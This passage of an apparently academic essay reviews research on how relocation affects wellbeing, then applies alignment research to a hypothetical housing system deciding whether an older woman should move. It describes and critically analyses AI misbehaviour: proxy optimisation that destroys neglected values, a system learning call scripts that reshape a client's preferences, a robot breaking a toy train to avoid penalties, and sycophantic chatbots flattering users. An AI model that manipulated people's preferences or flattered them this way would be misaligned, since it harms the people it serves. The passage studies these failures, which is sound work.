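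Because some families left, the averages are also harder to apply to someone like Anna. Barnhardt and colleagues found no average harm to health or schooling, and they suggest that families who would have suffered left fairly quickly. That is only partly convincing, since about 85 per cent of those who moved in stayed for at least five years. But if leaving did protect some families, we can infer little from the average about people who can't go back, and giving Anna a few months to change her mind might not be enough.

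### Moving together or alone

The tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011 flooded nearly half of the city of Iwanuma. Researchers had happened to survey the city's older residents seven months earlier, so they didn't have to rely on survivors' memories of their lives before the disaster. *Residential relocation and change in social capital* (Hikichi, Sawada and colleagues, 2017) compared the answers of 3,421 residents before the disaster and two and a half years after it. Seventy-nine had moved with their old community into a village of prefabricated houses. Another 96 had moved individually, into public housing assigned by lottery or into homes they rented, bought or built.

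The people who moved as a group saw their friends more often than before, though they had about as many friends. On a scale from 1 (rarely) to 6 (almost every day), their average rose from 3.93 to 4.40. Relative to people who hadn't moved, they also rose on an index that combined meeting friends with going to clubs, while those who moved individually fell. Their houses in the village were worse than their old ones. They resembled shipping containers and had little privacy, and many were cold in winter. But the group kept their neighbours, whereas the winners in Ahmedabad got better houses farther from their families.

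Nobody drew lots to decide who went which way. City officials asked survivors to choose while they were still in emergency shelters, and their choices could depend on family size, convenience, or how badly they wanted to get out. Sociable people may well have preferred to go with the group. Hikichi and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by looking at how each person changed:

later score − earlier score = effect of the move + effect of other changes + chance.

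Someone who has always been outgoing scores high both times, so subtracting the first score from the second removes the effect of that trait. Subtraction can't remove the effect of something that changed between the two measurements and also influenced the decision to move, such as a new illness that led a widow to move near her daughter.

Most of the people who moved as a group came from the flooded area, so the researchers repeated the analysis for the 523 respondents who had lived there. The gain in socialising after group moves remained. The decline after individual moves became too small to distinguish from no change, although these people still trusted their community less and felt less attached to it. With only 42 individual movers, a moderate decline would have been easy to miss. So the study gives better evidence that moving together preserved people's social lives than that moving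 alone damaged them.

The advantage looks less clear over a longer period. *Six-year follow-up study of residential displacement and health outcomes*, by Hikichi, Aida and colleagues, tracked residents who had moved in different ways, some more than once. According to Univ Journal, a Japanese news site, the body mass index of the 51 people who moved into the prefabricated houses rose by 0.79, or about two kilograms for someone 1.6 metres tall. Their scores on a depression scale also rose by 1.5 points. The 63 who moved into public housing for disaster victims showed neither change. The 119 who moved individually declined in cognition and in their ability to manage everyday life.

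The prefabricated houses are a more likely cause of the weight gain than company is, and the low mood may not be due to company either. *Mediation of the relationship between home loss and worsened cardiometabolic profiles* (2020) attributes about 73 per cent of the increase in body mass index after losing a home to moving into such housing. Residents may have eaten more ready meals because their kitchens were cramped, and they may also have often eaten and drunk together. The cognitive decline among individual movers could be partly due to selection, because people whose memory is starting to fail have a reason to move near relatives.

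Nine years after the tsunami, Shiba, Hikichi and colleagues, in *Long-Term Associations between Disaster-Related Home Loss and Health and Well-Being*, compared survivors who had completely lost their homes with others from the same city on 34 measures. Those who had lost their homes were less attached to their communities by 0.60 standard deviations, a large gap, and had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. There was modest evidence that they were less happy. As with the widowed Australians, the loss was hardest to see in life satisfaction, with little evidence that they were less satisfied with their lives. They had been poorer and less educated before the disaster, and the researchers allowed for this. But the first survey hadn't asked about happiness, so some of them may have been less happy to begin with.

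Evidence from Japan's 2011 disaster gives some support to keeping people together. Some local governments moved whole communities into temporary housing, while others placed households separately to get them into decent conditions sooner. *The Effects of Post-disaster Temporary Housing Approaches on Well-being Restoration in Japan*, by Uchida, Yukutake and colleagues, used a 2023 web survey and found higher subjective wellbeing among households that had kept their community ties. Differences between local policies are a better basis for comparison than survivors' own choices, though towns that kept communities together may have differed in other ways.

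*Does disaster-related relocation impact mental health via changes in group participation* covers 828 older people in one town after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake. Before any adjustment, 34 per cent of those who moved to temporary housing had experienced a major depressive episode, compared with 23 per cent of those who moved elsewhere and 10 per cent of those who stayed put. But only about 6 per cent of the people in temporary housing had stopped taking part in community groups, so this can't explain most of the difference. Damage to their homes and fear during the earthquake may have mattered more.

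### Moves that left people better off

Most research on disasters links moving with worse health. But *Learning From Natural Experiments to Accelerate Demographic Research on Climate-Related Threats* notes exceptions among people who left places with long-standing hazards. Some of the best evidence on relocation comes from these moves.

In the 1990s the US government ran a housing experiment called Moving to Opportunity with about 4,600 families who lived in public housing in very poor areas of five cities. The families had volunteered, mostly to get away from gangs and drugs. A lottery gave one group vouchers that they could use only in areas with little poverty, a second group ordinary housing vouchers, and a third group no new voucher. Slightly fewer than half of the first group used their vouchers to move.

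Jens Ludwig and colleagues reported in *Science* (2012) that ten to fifteen years later, the adults' earnings hadn't improved, but they were happier. Living in a neighbourhood where the poverty rate was 13 percentage points lower raised their subjective wellbeing by as much as the usual gap between people whose yearly incomes differ by $13,000, a big effect for families living on about $20,000. If the researchers had measured only income and employment, as much of the Indian survey did, they would have seen almost no benefit. The Indian winners' mood may therefore have improved or worsened without anyone knowing.

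The results for children were mixed. Ronald Kessler and colleagues (2014) found that boys whose families were offered the restricted vouchers had more mental illness as teenagers. About 7 per cent had recently had major depression, compared with 3.5 per cent of boys in the group without vouchers. Girls whose families were offered ordinary vouchers had less depression than other girls. Lost friendships might explain some of the boys' trouble. Barnhardt and colleagues mention earlier findings that fewer young people in the experiment had a close friend after moving, and that boys saw less of friends from their old neighbourhood. Yet Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz (2016) found from tax records that children who moved before they were 13 earned about 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties than they otherwise would have, while those who moved as teenagers earned slightly less.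 The disruption seems to have harmed both age groups, but the younger children had more years to benefit from the better neighbourhood.

In January 1973, a volcanic eruption in Iceland created something close to an experiment. Everyone had to flee the fishing town on the Westman Islands, and lava buried about a third of the houses. Most people whose homes survived returned. Families who had lost theirs received compensation and were much more likely to settle elsewhere. *The Gift of Moving*, by Emi Nakamura, Jósef Sigurdsson and Jón Steinsson, compares the two groups, on the reasonable assumption that whether a house was destroyed had nothing to do with the talents of the children who lived there.

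Children and young people who moved because of the lava got much more education and earned far more over their lives. Their parents ended up slightly worse off financially. The town was prosperous, so escaping poverty can't explain the children's gains. The economists suggest that an island where nearly everyone depends on fishing suits some people very well, but that a child who would make a good lawyer gains a great deal by leaving. This is useful evidence against the idea that people are always best off where they have roots. But the study measured only schooling and income, and people who earned more after moving might still have missed their relatives.

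Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Tatyana Deryugina and David Molitor (2020) followed older and disabled people on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, who had been living in the city, and compared them with similar people in other cities. Despite the deaths in the storm, the share of the New Orleans group still alive eight years later was about 2 percentage points higher than it would have been without the hurricane, or roughly one extra survivor for every fifty people. Most of the improvement came from people who moved to places with lower death rates.

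Living longer matters under any theory on which the extra years are good. Two more years at 60 points would outweigh a lot of grief in the calculation for Anna's ten years. But the survival figures don't measure how good those years were. Shiba and colleagues cite a study of younger Katrina survivors who still had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress twelve years later. The same disaster can lengthen some people's lives and leave others with fear that mortality figures don't capture.

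### Moving into and between care homes

Anna is 72, and many people her age dread moving into a care home. Evidence on the effects of this move is hard to interpret because people usually go into care when their health is already getting worse. If they are more confused six months later, the illness that made the move necessary may be the cause. Moves between care homes are a better test, especially when a home closes and everyone has to leave.

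Most of the studies in *Health Effects of the Relocation of Patients With Dementia*, a 2019 review by Frank Ryman and colleagues, reported that people with dementia did worse after moving, whether physically, mentally, or in how they behaved and coped from day to day. Higher stress was the most common effect. Ryman and colleagues recommend against moving people with dementia unless the move is carefully planned. This fits the earlier example of people in St Louis who relied on labels and reminders in their homes.

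But the harm isn't inevitable. Jon Glasby, Kerry Allen and Suzanne Robinson (2019) studied the closure of care homes in an English city and concluded that some residents' lives could improve when staff handled the closure well, even though the process was distressing. Such surveys tend to make moves look better than they were, because residents who have died or become too ill can't answer the later questions. The finding is still worth taking seriously, since some of the homes that close are poor places to live.

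A 1977 analysis by Richard Schulz and Gail Brenner helps explain why results vary so much. They argued that the effects of moving older people depend on how much control the people have over the move, how well they can predict what will happen, and how much control they have in the new place compared with the old one. A resident who visited the new home and chose her room may do better there than one who was brought by ambulance without warning. But residents who could visit and choose were probably healthier to begin with, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of control.

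### What separates good moves from bad

The moves people chose were not always the ones that went well. The Icelandic children had no say and gained a great deal, while the women in Ahmedabad lobbied for their houses and mostly ended up living somewhere else. Having a choice after the move seems to matter more. The Indian winners could go back to the city, but the West Enders had no neighbourhood left to return to. If the housing service kept Anna's house empty for a few years, that would probably help her more than another signature on the transfer form. It would also keep a house from another family, which is a serious drawback.

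The Japanese evidence suggests that people should be able to move together with the people they know. However, the people who moved in groups also moved into prefabricated houses, so it is hard to separate the effect of the neighbours from the effect of the housing. Randomly assigning similar people to move with or without their friends into the same kind of housing would have given stronger evidence. Barnhardt and colleagues recommend moving whole neighbourhoods together, or improving slums without moving anyone. *Evaluation of Trust Within a Community After Survivor Relocation* points out that moving a whole group also puts pressure on the people already living at the destination. In Anna's case, the obvious thing to try is offering her sister a flat as well.

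Age matters partly because it affects what people can gain from moving. The large benefits in Iceland and in Moving to Opportunity were in education and earnings, and went to people young enough to have a career ahead of them. A pensioner can't benefit that way, and she has fewer years to replace friends it took decades to make. But the New Orleans results show that old people can also gain from a new place, if it keeps them alive longer.

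The place people leave may matter even more. The West End and the housing projects in Moving to Opportunity were both poor areas, and an official might have described them in similar terms. But many West Enders loved their neighbourhood, while the families in the experiment had volunteered to leave theirs. Evidence that people became happier after leaving a dangerous housing project therefore gives little reason to think Anna will be happier away from a street she likes, unless her stairs are as dangerous as the gangs were.

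Whether a move looks good depends on what researchers measure. If Ludwig and colleagues had measured only adults' pay, they would have found no benefit, and the Icelandic economists might have found a less positive result if they had asked the parents how often they saw their old neighbours. None of the studies can settle whether company is part of a person's good or only makes her feel better, because people who lose friends usually feel worse too. Iwanuma was a partial exception. Nine years later, people who had lost their homes felt much less attached to the community around them but were about as satisfied with their lives as anyone else. A hedonist or a life-satisfaction theorist could call that a fairly good recovery, but someone who thinks that belonging to a community is good in itself would say that they were still missing something.

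## How an AI system optimising preferences or happiness can misjudge a move

Suppose the housing service lets a computer system make its decisions, and the system predicts how each possible move would turn out and picks the one with the highest score. Researchers who studied relocation missed some gains and losses because they hadn't asked about them, and a system that learns from the service's records could easily miss the same things. It could also misjudge a move because its designers gave it the wrong goal.

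### Four things a system could pursue

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people who want AI to be aligned with someone may mean quite different things. The system could follow her instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or moral values. For a housing system, the most likely targets are:

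- measured happiness, such as the score Anna gives when the service rings each month
- choices, such as her signature on the transfer form
- stated approval, such as her rating of the system's proposal
- informed preferences, such as her likely refusal if she had known about the missing boxes.

A person's choice, approval and happiness can easily differ from her informed preference. Anna might sign the form because the stairs frighten her, tell the caller that the plan sounds lovely because he has been kind, and rate her life eight out of ten a year later. All three would count in favour of the move, but her informed preference may still be to stay.

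The machine in Yudkowsky's story pursues happiness because its maker thought happiness included every other wish. It overrides the other three targets: the marriage Stephen chose, his protests, and what it knows people would have wanted if they had foreseen the result. The machine doesn't aim to satisfy preferences, so the story is a poor objection to systems that do.

A hedonist could say that the machine pursued the right goal and only wronged people in how it pursued it. But a real system would have to rely on a measurement of pleasure, and Anna's answer on the telephone is not the same as how pleasant her month has been.

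In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. They chose often-cited papers from 2016 to 2024 that build on four influential ones, so their finding may not hold for the newest work.

### Scoring the house and the flat

Suppose the system rates each home from 0 to 10 on its warmth, its safety, the care available nearby and the mood it predicts for Anna after a year, and averages the scores. The house gets 5, 5, 7 and 7, an average of 6. The flat gets 9, 8, 8 and 7, an average of 8, so the system recommends the flat.

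A designer who has read about the women in Ahmedabad might add a term for the number of friends nearby, with one point for each friend up to ten. Anna has ten at home, counting her sister and some of the choir, and none in the new city. The house now averages 6.8 and the flat 6.4, so the system recommends that she stay. But if the system can also sign her up for a befriending scheme, three volunteers who count as friends are enough to raise the flat to 7.0, and it recommends the move again.

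This is still an improvement, since Anna will be better off with three new friends than with none. But the term treats her sister as one of ten friends, replaceable by anyone else.

Suppose the designer replaces that term with two others. One gives ten points if Anna lives next door to her sister, and the other gives ten if she lives in the house she has had for forty years. The house then averages 7.3 and the flat 5.3, and adding any number of volunteers would not close the gap.

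| What the system scores | House | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, safety, care and mood | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| The same, plus friends nearby | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| The same, after it supplies three friends | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| The original four, plus her sister and her house by name | 7.3 | 5.3 |

The best way to raise the flat's score is now to offer Anna's sister the flat next door, which brings the score to 7.0. This is a sensible suggestion that the system would have had no reason to make when it counted only friends.

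Naming the sister works only if the system checks who she is. If it goes by her face and voice, it will give a replica the full ten points. The names also don't determine how much the sister should count. If Anna's stairs were dangerous enough, the flat ought to be the better choice even after the system had recorded exactly what she would lose.

A list of objective goods can have the same problem as the count of friends. Gabriel notes that the most common accounts of wellbeing include social relationships, along with health, shelter and autonomy. A system that promoted social relationships in general could replace all of Anna's with new ones and report success.

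### What happens to things the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed how badly things can go when an AI system optimises an incomplete score. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. The designers give the system a proxy that covers only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so once they run out, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

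They first prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

That needn't be bad for the person, because the gains might be worth it. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the gains can't be worth it. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, any system that fully optimises any incomplete proxy will eventually leave the person below any given level of utility.

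A small example shows how this happens. Suppose Anna has £100 a week for heating and for train fares to her sister, and that

U = √(heating) + √(fares).

If she spends £10 on heating and £90 on fares, U is about 12.6. A system that counts only warmth moves money from fares into heating. U peaks at about 14.1 when the split reaches £50 each. But the system's own score is still rising, so the system continues until all £100 goes on heating and U has dropped to 10, lower than at the start. Her loss is limited here only because spending on fares can't go below zero.

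The theorem is about where continued optimisation ends up, so it doesn't show that moving Anna once will harm her. The early steps may do her good, as they do in this example and in the researchers' example of a website that ranks posts. The harm also depends on whether warmth and company compete, and a warm flat in her own street would let Anna keep her sister's company. But moving to another city is a very large step, and it could immediately take her from too little warmth to far too little company.

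Designers can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a system that can reach a goal worth M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. If the designers also give it M/20 for every moment it spends at a stepping stone on the way, it does best by staying there forever. For example, if M is 100 and the system can reach the goal once in a thousand steps, with no reward in between, pursuing the goal earns an average of 0.1 a step, while waiting at the stepping stone earns 5. The example is artificial, but warmth in Anna's score is also partly a means. A service that awarded points for warm rooms because people in warm rooms have visitors might keep rooms warm without ever helping people have visitors.

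### Attachments that nobody has threatened

Designers often forget to tell an AI system about things people care about, because nothing has ever gone wrong with those things. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, suggested recovering some of these forgotten preferences from how people have left their surroundings. In their main example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to tell it to avoid a vase on the way. The robot's software considers various things Alice might want, simulates how she would have acted in the past if she had wanted each one, and works out which best explains the room as it is now. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she might well have walked into it by now. The vase is intact, so the software infers that she wants it kept that way, and the robot goes round it.

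This could help with some of Anna's belongings. If she has kept several boxes of photographs through forty years of clearing out cupboards, she probably wants them.

The method worked in several small simulated rooms but failed in one that Shah and colleagues built to show its limits. In that room, the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, so finding it unbroken was no evidence that she cared about it. The software gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it. The software did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting point, because she would have had to avoid the vase on some of her possible routes.

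Anna's attachment to her sister is like Alice's wish to keep the distant vase. Her sister has never planned to leave, and nobody has offered Anna a better house elsewhere, so Anna has never had to give anything up to stay near her sister. But she has often turned up the heating and complained about the stairs. A system that learned from her behaviour would find plenty of evidence that she wants warmth and safety, and very little that she wants to be near her sister. Gabriel argues more generally that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people actually face.

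Shah and colleagues mention an even more basic preference that their method would miss. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so the software can't infer this preference from the oxygen's presence. Similarly, Anna may have done nothing to make her sister live next door. The researchers also gave the software a list of features to consider, including the number of broken vases. A housing system whose list didn't include sisters couldn't learn that Anna cares about hers, however long it observed her.

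### Preferences that the move has changed

Before she leaves, Anna might rate life at home 8 and life in the flat 5. A year later, she might rate home 5 and the flat 8. A system that uses her later ratings will record the move as a gain of three points, while one that uses her earlier ratings will record a loss of three.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes the problem formally. In the usual model of AI decision-making, a fixed reward function scores each step from one situation to the next. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, written R_θ, where θ represents what the person currently cares about. The system's actions can change θ, so the same quiet evening in the flat might score 3 before Anna adapts and 8 afterwards. If the system adds up the scores, each based on what Anna cares about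 at the time, it can raise the total either by improving her evenings or by getting her to expect less of them.

This can happen without anyone at the housing service intending it. The system might try different scripts for its monthly calls and keep those that lead to higher scores later. If clients give slightly higher scores when the script leaves out their old home, the system will learn not to mention it.

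Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and found that each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. For example, if the system could move Anna only when every person she might become would approve, it would probably have to leave her on the dangerous stairs, because some possible future Anna would always object. The result suggests that engineers can't avoid the philosophers' dispute about which Anna's preferences count by finding a better formula.

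### Whether the target is at fault

Someone who thinks AI systems should satisfy informed preferences can say that these are all mistakes about what Anna wants. An informed Anna would want to go on living beside her actual sister, not a replica. She would know how dangerous the stairs were and could decide how much risk to accept. She could also have views about her own future, such as not wanting the service to talk her out of missing home. A system that knew all this would give her attachments their full weight. If a system overlooks them, its designers need to improve how it infers her preferences, not change its target.

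Both the mathematics and the story support this defence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure the damage by the person's own utility, and a system that directly pursued that utility would not cause the damage. Stephen's machine has information about what informed people would have wanted, and if it had acted on that information, Stephen would have woken up at home.

The defence seems right about most of what Anna has lost. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough reply to it, arguing that preferences contain too little information to represent what people value. A ranking that puts the house above the flat doesn't record why Anna prefers the house. She may want to look after her sister, or she may be afraid of strangers. The service could respond to the first reason by finding her sister a flat too, and to the second by introducing Anna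 to the new neighbours before she decides. The paper also argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often when first asked to choose.

If so, there may be no complete ranking. Anna may be sure that she wants both a safe staircase and her sister, but have no idea how much of one she would give up for the other. A system that gives each option a single utility number has to rank them all anyway. Tan and colleagues suggest that systems could instead use several numbers, or ranges, and leave some options unranked.

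They also think that inferring preferences is harder than the defence assumes. A common model supposes that people usually choose what they prefer but sometimes slip up. With only two options, it gives

probability that Anna stays = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more she values staying and β is how reliably she acts on her values. If d is 2 and β is 1, she stays about 88 per cent of the time. If d is 1 and β is 2, the answer is the same. So the system can't tell from these choices alone whether Anna has a strong attachment that she acts on unreliably or a weaker one that she acts on consistently. The same behaviour even fits a person who prefers the flat and reliably chooses what she doesn't want. Tan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that favouring simpler explanations of people's behaviour doesn't remove this problem. Someone has to add assumptions about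 how people reason.

Talking to Anna would help, but the word "informed" also needs interpretation. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a theory of preferences can't by itself settle what counts as full information. The service could tell Anna that most people who move feel better within a few years, or it could have her spend a week in the flat without ringing her sister. Both would inform her, but they might push her in opposite directions, so whoever decides what she needs to know partly decides what she will want.

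The defence therefore doesn't resolve every case. In one, Anna can't rank the options even when she knows everything relevant. In another, her past has taught her to want little. Gabriel notes that a person can be informed and reason well about means whatever their aims, so better information may not restore desires that a hard life has removed. The defence also has no clear answer if the earlier and later Annas are both well informed and still disagree. Finally, even Anna's well-informed preferences don't represent her sister's.

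The adapted Anna is not necessarily such a case. If she wanted her old life before the move and would still want it on reflection, a system aimed at informed preferences would recognise her loss. It would also recognise the deceived Anna's loss, because she would object as soon as she learned about the replicas.

### Chatbots that take people's side

Systems that pursue stated approval can do damage in a different way. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people which of several answers they prefer, then making similar answers more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works well for summaries or computer code, which people can judge at once, but badly for advice about relationships, where the answer someone likes may not be the one that helps. They describe a person who keeps asking whether someone's vague romantic signals mean anything. Comforting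 replies will please her each time, but weeks of them may delay an honest look at the situation.

The clearest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which also appeared in *Science* in 2026. The experiments compared a sycophantic AI model, which tends to side with the user, with a non-sycophantic one. Participants considered a hypothetical conflict with another person in one experiment and chatted live with the AI in the other. Those who got the sycophantic responses were less willing to act to repair the conflict, by 28 per cent in the hypothetical experiment and 10 per cent in the live one. The live result's coefficient appears as positive in the paper, but its confidence interval runs from −0.75 to −0.22, so a minus sign is presumably missing.

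In both experiments, people trusted the sycophantic model more, thought its responses were better and were more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, but a developer who did would be rewarding the responses that made people less willing to reconcile.

In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider her point of view, which may explain the effect. However, the experiments measured what people said they would do, so the results don't show how many relationships suffered. The smaller effect in the live chats is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

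If Anna had quarrelled with her sister the week before the transfer form arrived, she might ask a chatbot whether she was right to be angry. If it said yes, she might not make up with her sister and might sign the form. The housing system would then count both her choice and her stated approval in favour of the flat. The chatbot's flattery would have weakened the attachment to her sister that the housing system was supposed to detect.

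### Asking first and moving slowly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for incomplete scores. One is to keep everything the proxy leaves out unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. For Anna, the system would make her house warmer and put a rail on the stairs. But the system has to protect many things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy as the system goes along. In the worst case, this doesn't help at all. A system that might destroy something precious for a tiny gain is safe only if she switches it off at once. To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world much between one check and the next. The proxy should then contain whatever has the highest sensitivity, which they define for each attribute i as

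(∂U/∂s_i) ÷ (∂C/∂s_i).

An attribute's sensitivity is how much a little more of it would add to the person's utility, relative to how much of the shared resources it would use. As the system works, the sensitivities change, and she updates the list. Each round then provably leaves her better off until the leading attributes matter equally.

A single move to another city doesn't meet the condition about small steps. A month's trial in the flat comes closer, particularly if somebody asks Anna at the end what she has missed. She may not have known beforehand that she would miss the choir. Keeping her house free in the meantime costs money, and repeated questions may be a burden to someone who is ill or confused. She must also be able to say no at each stage, so the system mustn't gain anything by making it harder for her to refuse.

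A rule against changing things can go wrong too. Shah and colleagues tested one in a room with a toy train running round a track. The robot lost points whenever the room differed from its starting state, so it broke the train to stop it moving. In another version, the train needed a new battery, and rules that penalised side effects kept the robot from supplying one. A housing system that penalised every change might treat Anna's sister's retirement to Spain as damage to prevent, or refuse to move Anna out of a house with a failing boiler.

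Shah and colleagues' own method also tends to favour the way things are, because it assumes that people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. That is a reasonable guess about Anna's cupboards but a bad one about the home of a woman whose husband won't let her work. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the inferred wishes conflict with the task, the robot could point out the conflict and ask. This works well for Anna, but the woman may not be able to answer freely if her husband is listening.

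### Roles, reasons and training for wellbeing

Tan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A housing system would then have the duties of a good housing officer. It would get Anna's consent, find out who lives near her, tell her promptly when boxes went missing and never send a replica. Nobody would have to settle the theory of wellbeing first, because a decent officer does these things whether friendship is good in itself or only makes people happy.

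The weakness of this proposal is that a profession's standards can be wrong, as the ones that condemned Boston's West End arguably were. Letting residents help write the rules might have prevented that. But negotiation takes time, and the people with the most to lose from a move may be the least able to attend the meetings.

Edelman and colleagues propose giving AI systems "thick models of value", which record what people care about and why, and separate lasting values from cravings, passing fashions and outside pressure. In one of their examples, someone asks an assistant about health, and it finds out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. With Anna, such a system might learn that she wants to be nearby to help when her sister is ill, and look for two flats in the same building.

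Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples. It also requires a view about what counts as a value. They mention love, responsibility and community as values most people would recognise, and contrast them with mere tastes. Anna's feeling for forty-year-old notebooks could be wrongly classed as a taste. A system that filters out trivial wants therefore needs a way for her to correct it when it dismisses something that matters to her.

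Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to train at least one optional mode to aim at a person's long-term wellbeing instead of her approval of the next reply. Users could choose whether the system acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks things through with them, or a coach that challenges them. Developers could reward replies that help someone see another person's perspective, train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out, or check back with people later and favour conversations that led to less regret. Checking back comes closest to measuring long-term wellbeing, but it is the most expensive option and raises privacy problems.

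These measures would not automatically detect Anna's loss. One that Anderson and colleagues suggest is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but the losses of widows and tsunami survivors were hardest to see in their life satisfaction. Measuring regret could also miss the loss, because Anna may not regret the move if she adapts fully, and a system that learned to reduce regret might learn to help people forget. It would be better to ask her before the move what she hopes to keep, and to check afterwards whether she still has it.

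Paternalism is the obvious danger of training systems for people's own good. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who also want AI to support human flourishing, argue that a person may authorise a system to hold her to aims she has chosen, but that it shouldn't impose aims on her. Stephen never authorised anything, so the machine clearly violates this condition. Anderson and colleagues add that the system should explain briefly why it disagrees, and that users must be able to overrule it or switch the mode off. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and think someone should audit those too.

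These safeguards protect people like Anna, who know what they want and can say so. They offer less to someone who has learned from bad circumstances to ask for very little, because she may never turn the coach on, or may overrule it when it tells her she could leave. A system that pressed harder might help her, but it might press Anna just as hard to give up a house that a stranger would call unsuitable. It seems best to let such a system raise the possibility of leaving and make sure help is available, but not arrange the move on its own judgement of what is good for her, even though some people will stay in bad situations as a result.

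## Refugee placement by algorithm

Anna's housing system is imaginary, but several governments already use software to recommend where people should live. Researchers at Stanford University and ETH Zurich developed GeoMatch, which suggests a region for each newly arrived refugee. Agencies in Switzerland, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada have tried it. GeoMatch scores regions by how likely people are to find work there, so it uses employment as a proxy for a good placement. Officials can accept a suggestion or choose another region.

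### From old records to a recommendation

*Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) describes a method with three steps. Analysts train a separate statistical model for each location to predict employment, using the records of refugees who went there earlier. The records include age, sex, country of origin, languages and whether the person found a job. Because each location has its own model, a characteristic can count for more in one place than in another. In Switzerland, for instance, speaking French helps refugees more in the French-speaking cantons. The models then estimate a new arrival's chance of employment at every location.

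Officials place families together, so the next step combines the predictions for a family's adults. Bansak and colleagues prefer to use the chance that at least one of them finds work. For two adults with chances a and b, this is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b),

assuming that neither person's success affects the other's. Suppose a wife has a 60 per cent chance in one town and her husband has none, while in another town each has a 35 per cent chance. The formula gives 60 per cent for the first town and about 58 for the second. The Swiss version of GeoMatch averages the adults' predictions instead, which would give 30 and 35 and favour the second town. An apparently technical choice can therefore decide where a family lives.

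Finally, the software assigns families to locations to maximize the total across all families, within each location's quota. Suppose two towns have room for one family each, and the predicted chances of employment are as follows.

| | Weston | Easton |
|---|---|---|
| The Karimis | 60% | 50% |
| The Demirs | 55% | 20% |

Both families are more likely to find work in Weston. If the Karimis go there and the Demirs go to Easton, the expected number of families with work is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. If they swap, it is 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05. GeoMatch would therefore send the Karimis to Easton and the Demirs to Weston, which lowers the Karimis' chance of work by 10 percentage points and raises the Demirs' by 35. The calculation would be the same if the Karimis' oldest friends lived in Weston.

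In practice, families arrive one at a time, and each must be placed before the next arrives. The Swiss tool therefore simulates future arrivals to help keep scarce places free for the people likely to need them most. A family may miss out on its best canton because the place is being held for someone who hasn't reached Switzerland yet.

### Testing the algorithm on the past

In 2018 the developers could test GeoMatch only on old records. They took refugees who had already arrived, worked out where the algorithm would have sent them, and used the models to predict how many would have found work. For 919 people who came to the United States in the third quarter of 2016, employment after 90 days would have risen from 34 to 48 per cent. For 888 people who came to Switzerland in 2013, employment in the third year would have risen from 15 to 26 per cent.

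Such backtests can overstate an algorithm's benefits. If a model overestimates how well some people would do in Denver, the algorithm will tend to send them there, and a backtest that uses the same model will then count the overestimate as a gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated refugees whose employment no assignment could improve. The backtest method still showed gains of around 60 per cent.

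Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by re-estimating the American gains with other methods. One uses only the actual outcomes of people whom officials happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. On the original data, it gave a gain of 14.2 percentage points, close to the 13.2 from the models' predictions, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from just below zero to 28.8. On newer data, it gave only 4.3 points, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7, while two related methods gave about 8.5. The American gain was probably real, but these estimates leave its size very uncertain.

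### The Swiss trial

A randomised trial avoids the problem because it counts the jobs people actually get. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues reported what they believe is the first such trial in September 2026, in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration used a computer to randomly assign each eligible case (a refugee or a family) to one of two groups. One group received GeoMatch's recommendation of a canton, and the other received a canton drawn at random, which is close to normal Swiss practice. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which procedure had produced a recommendation.

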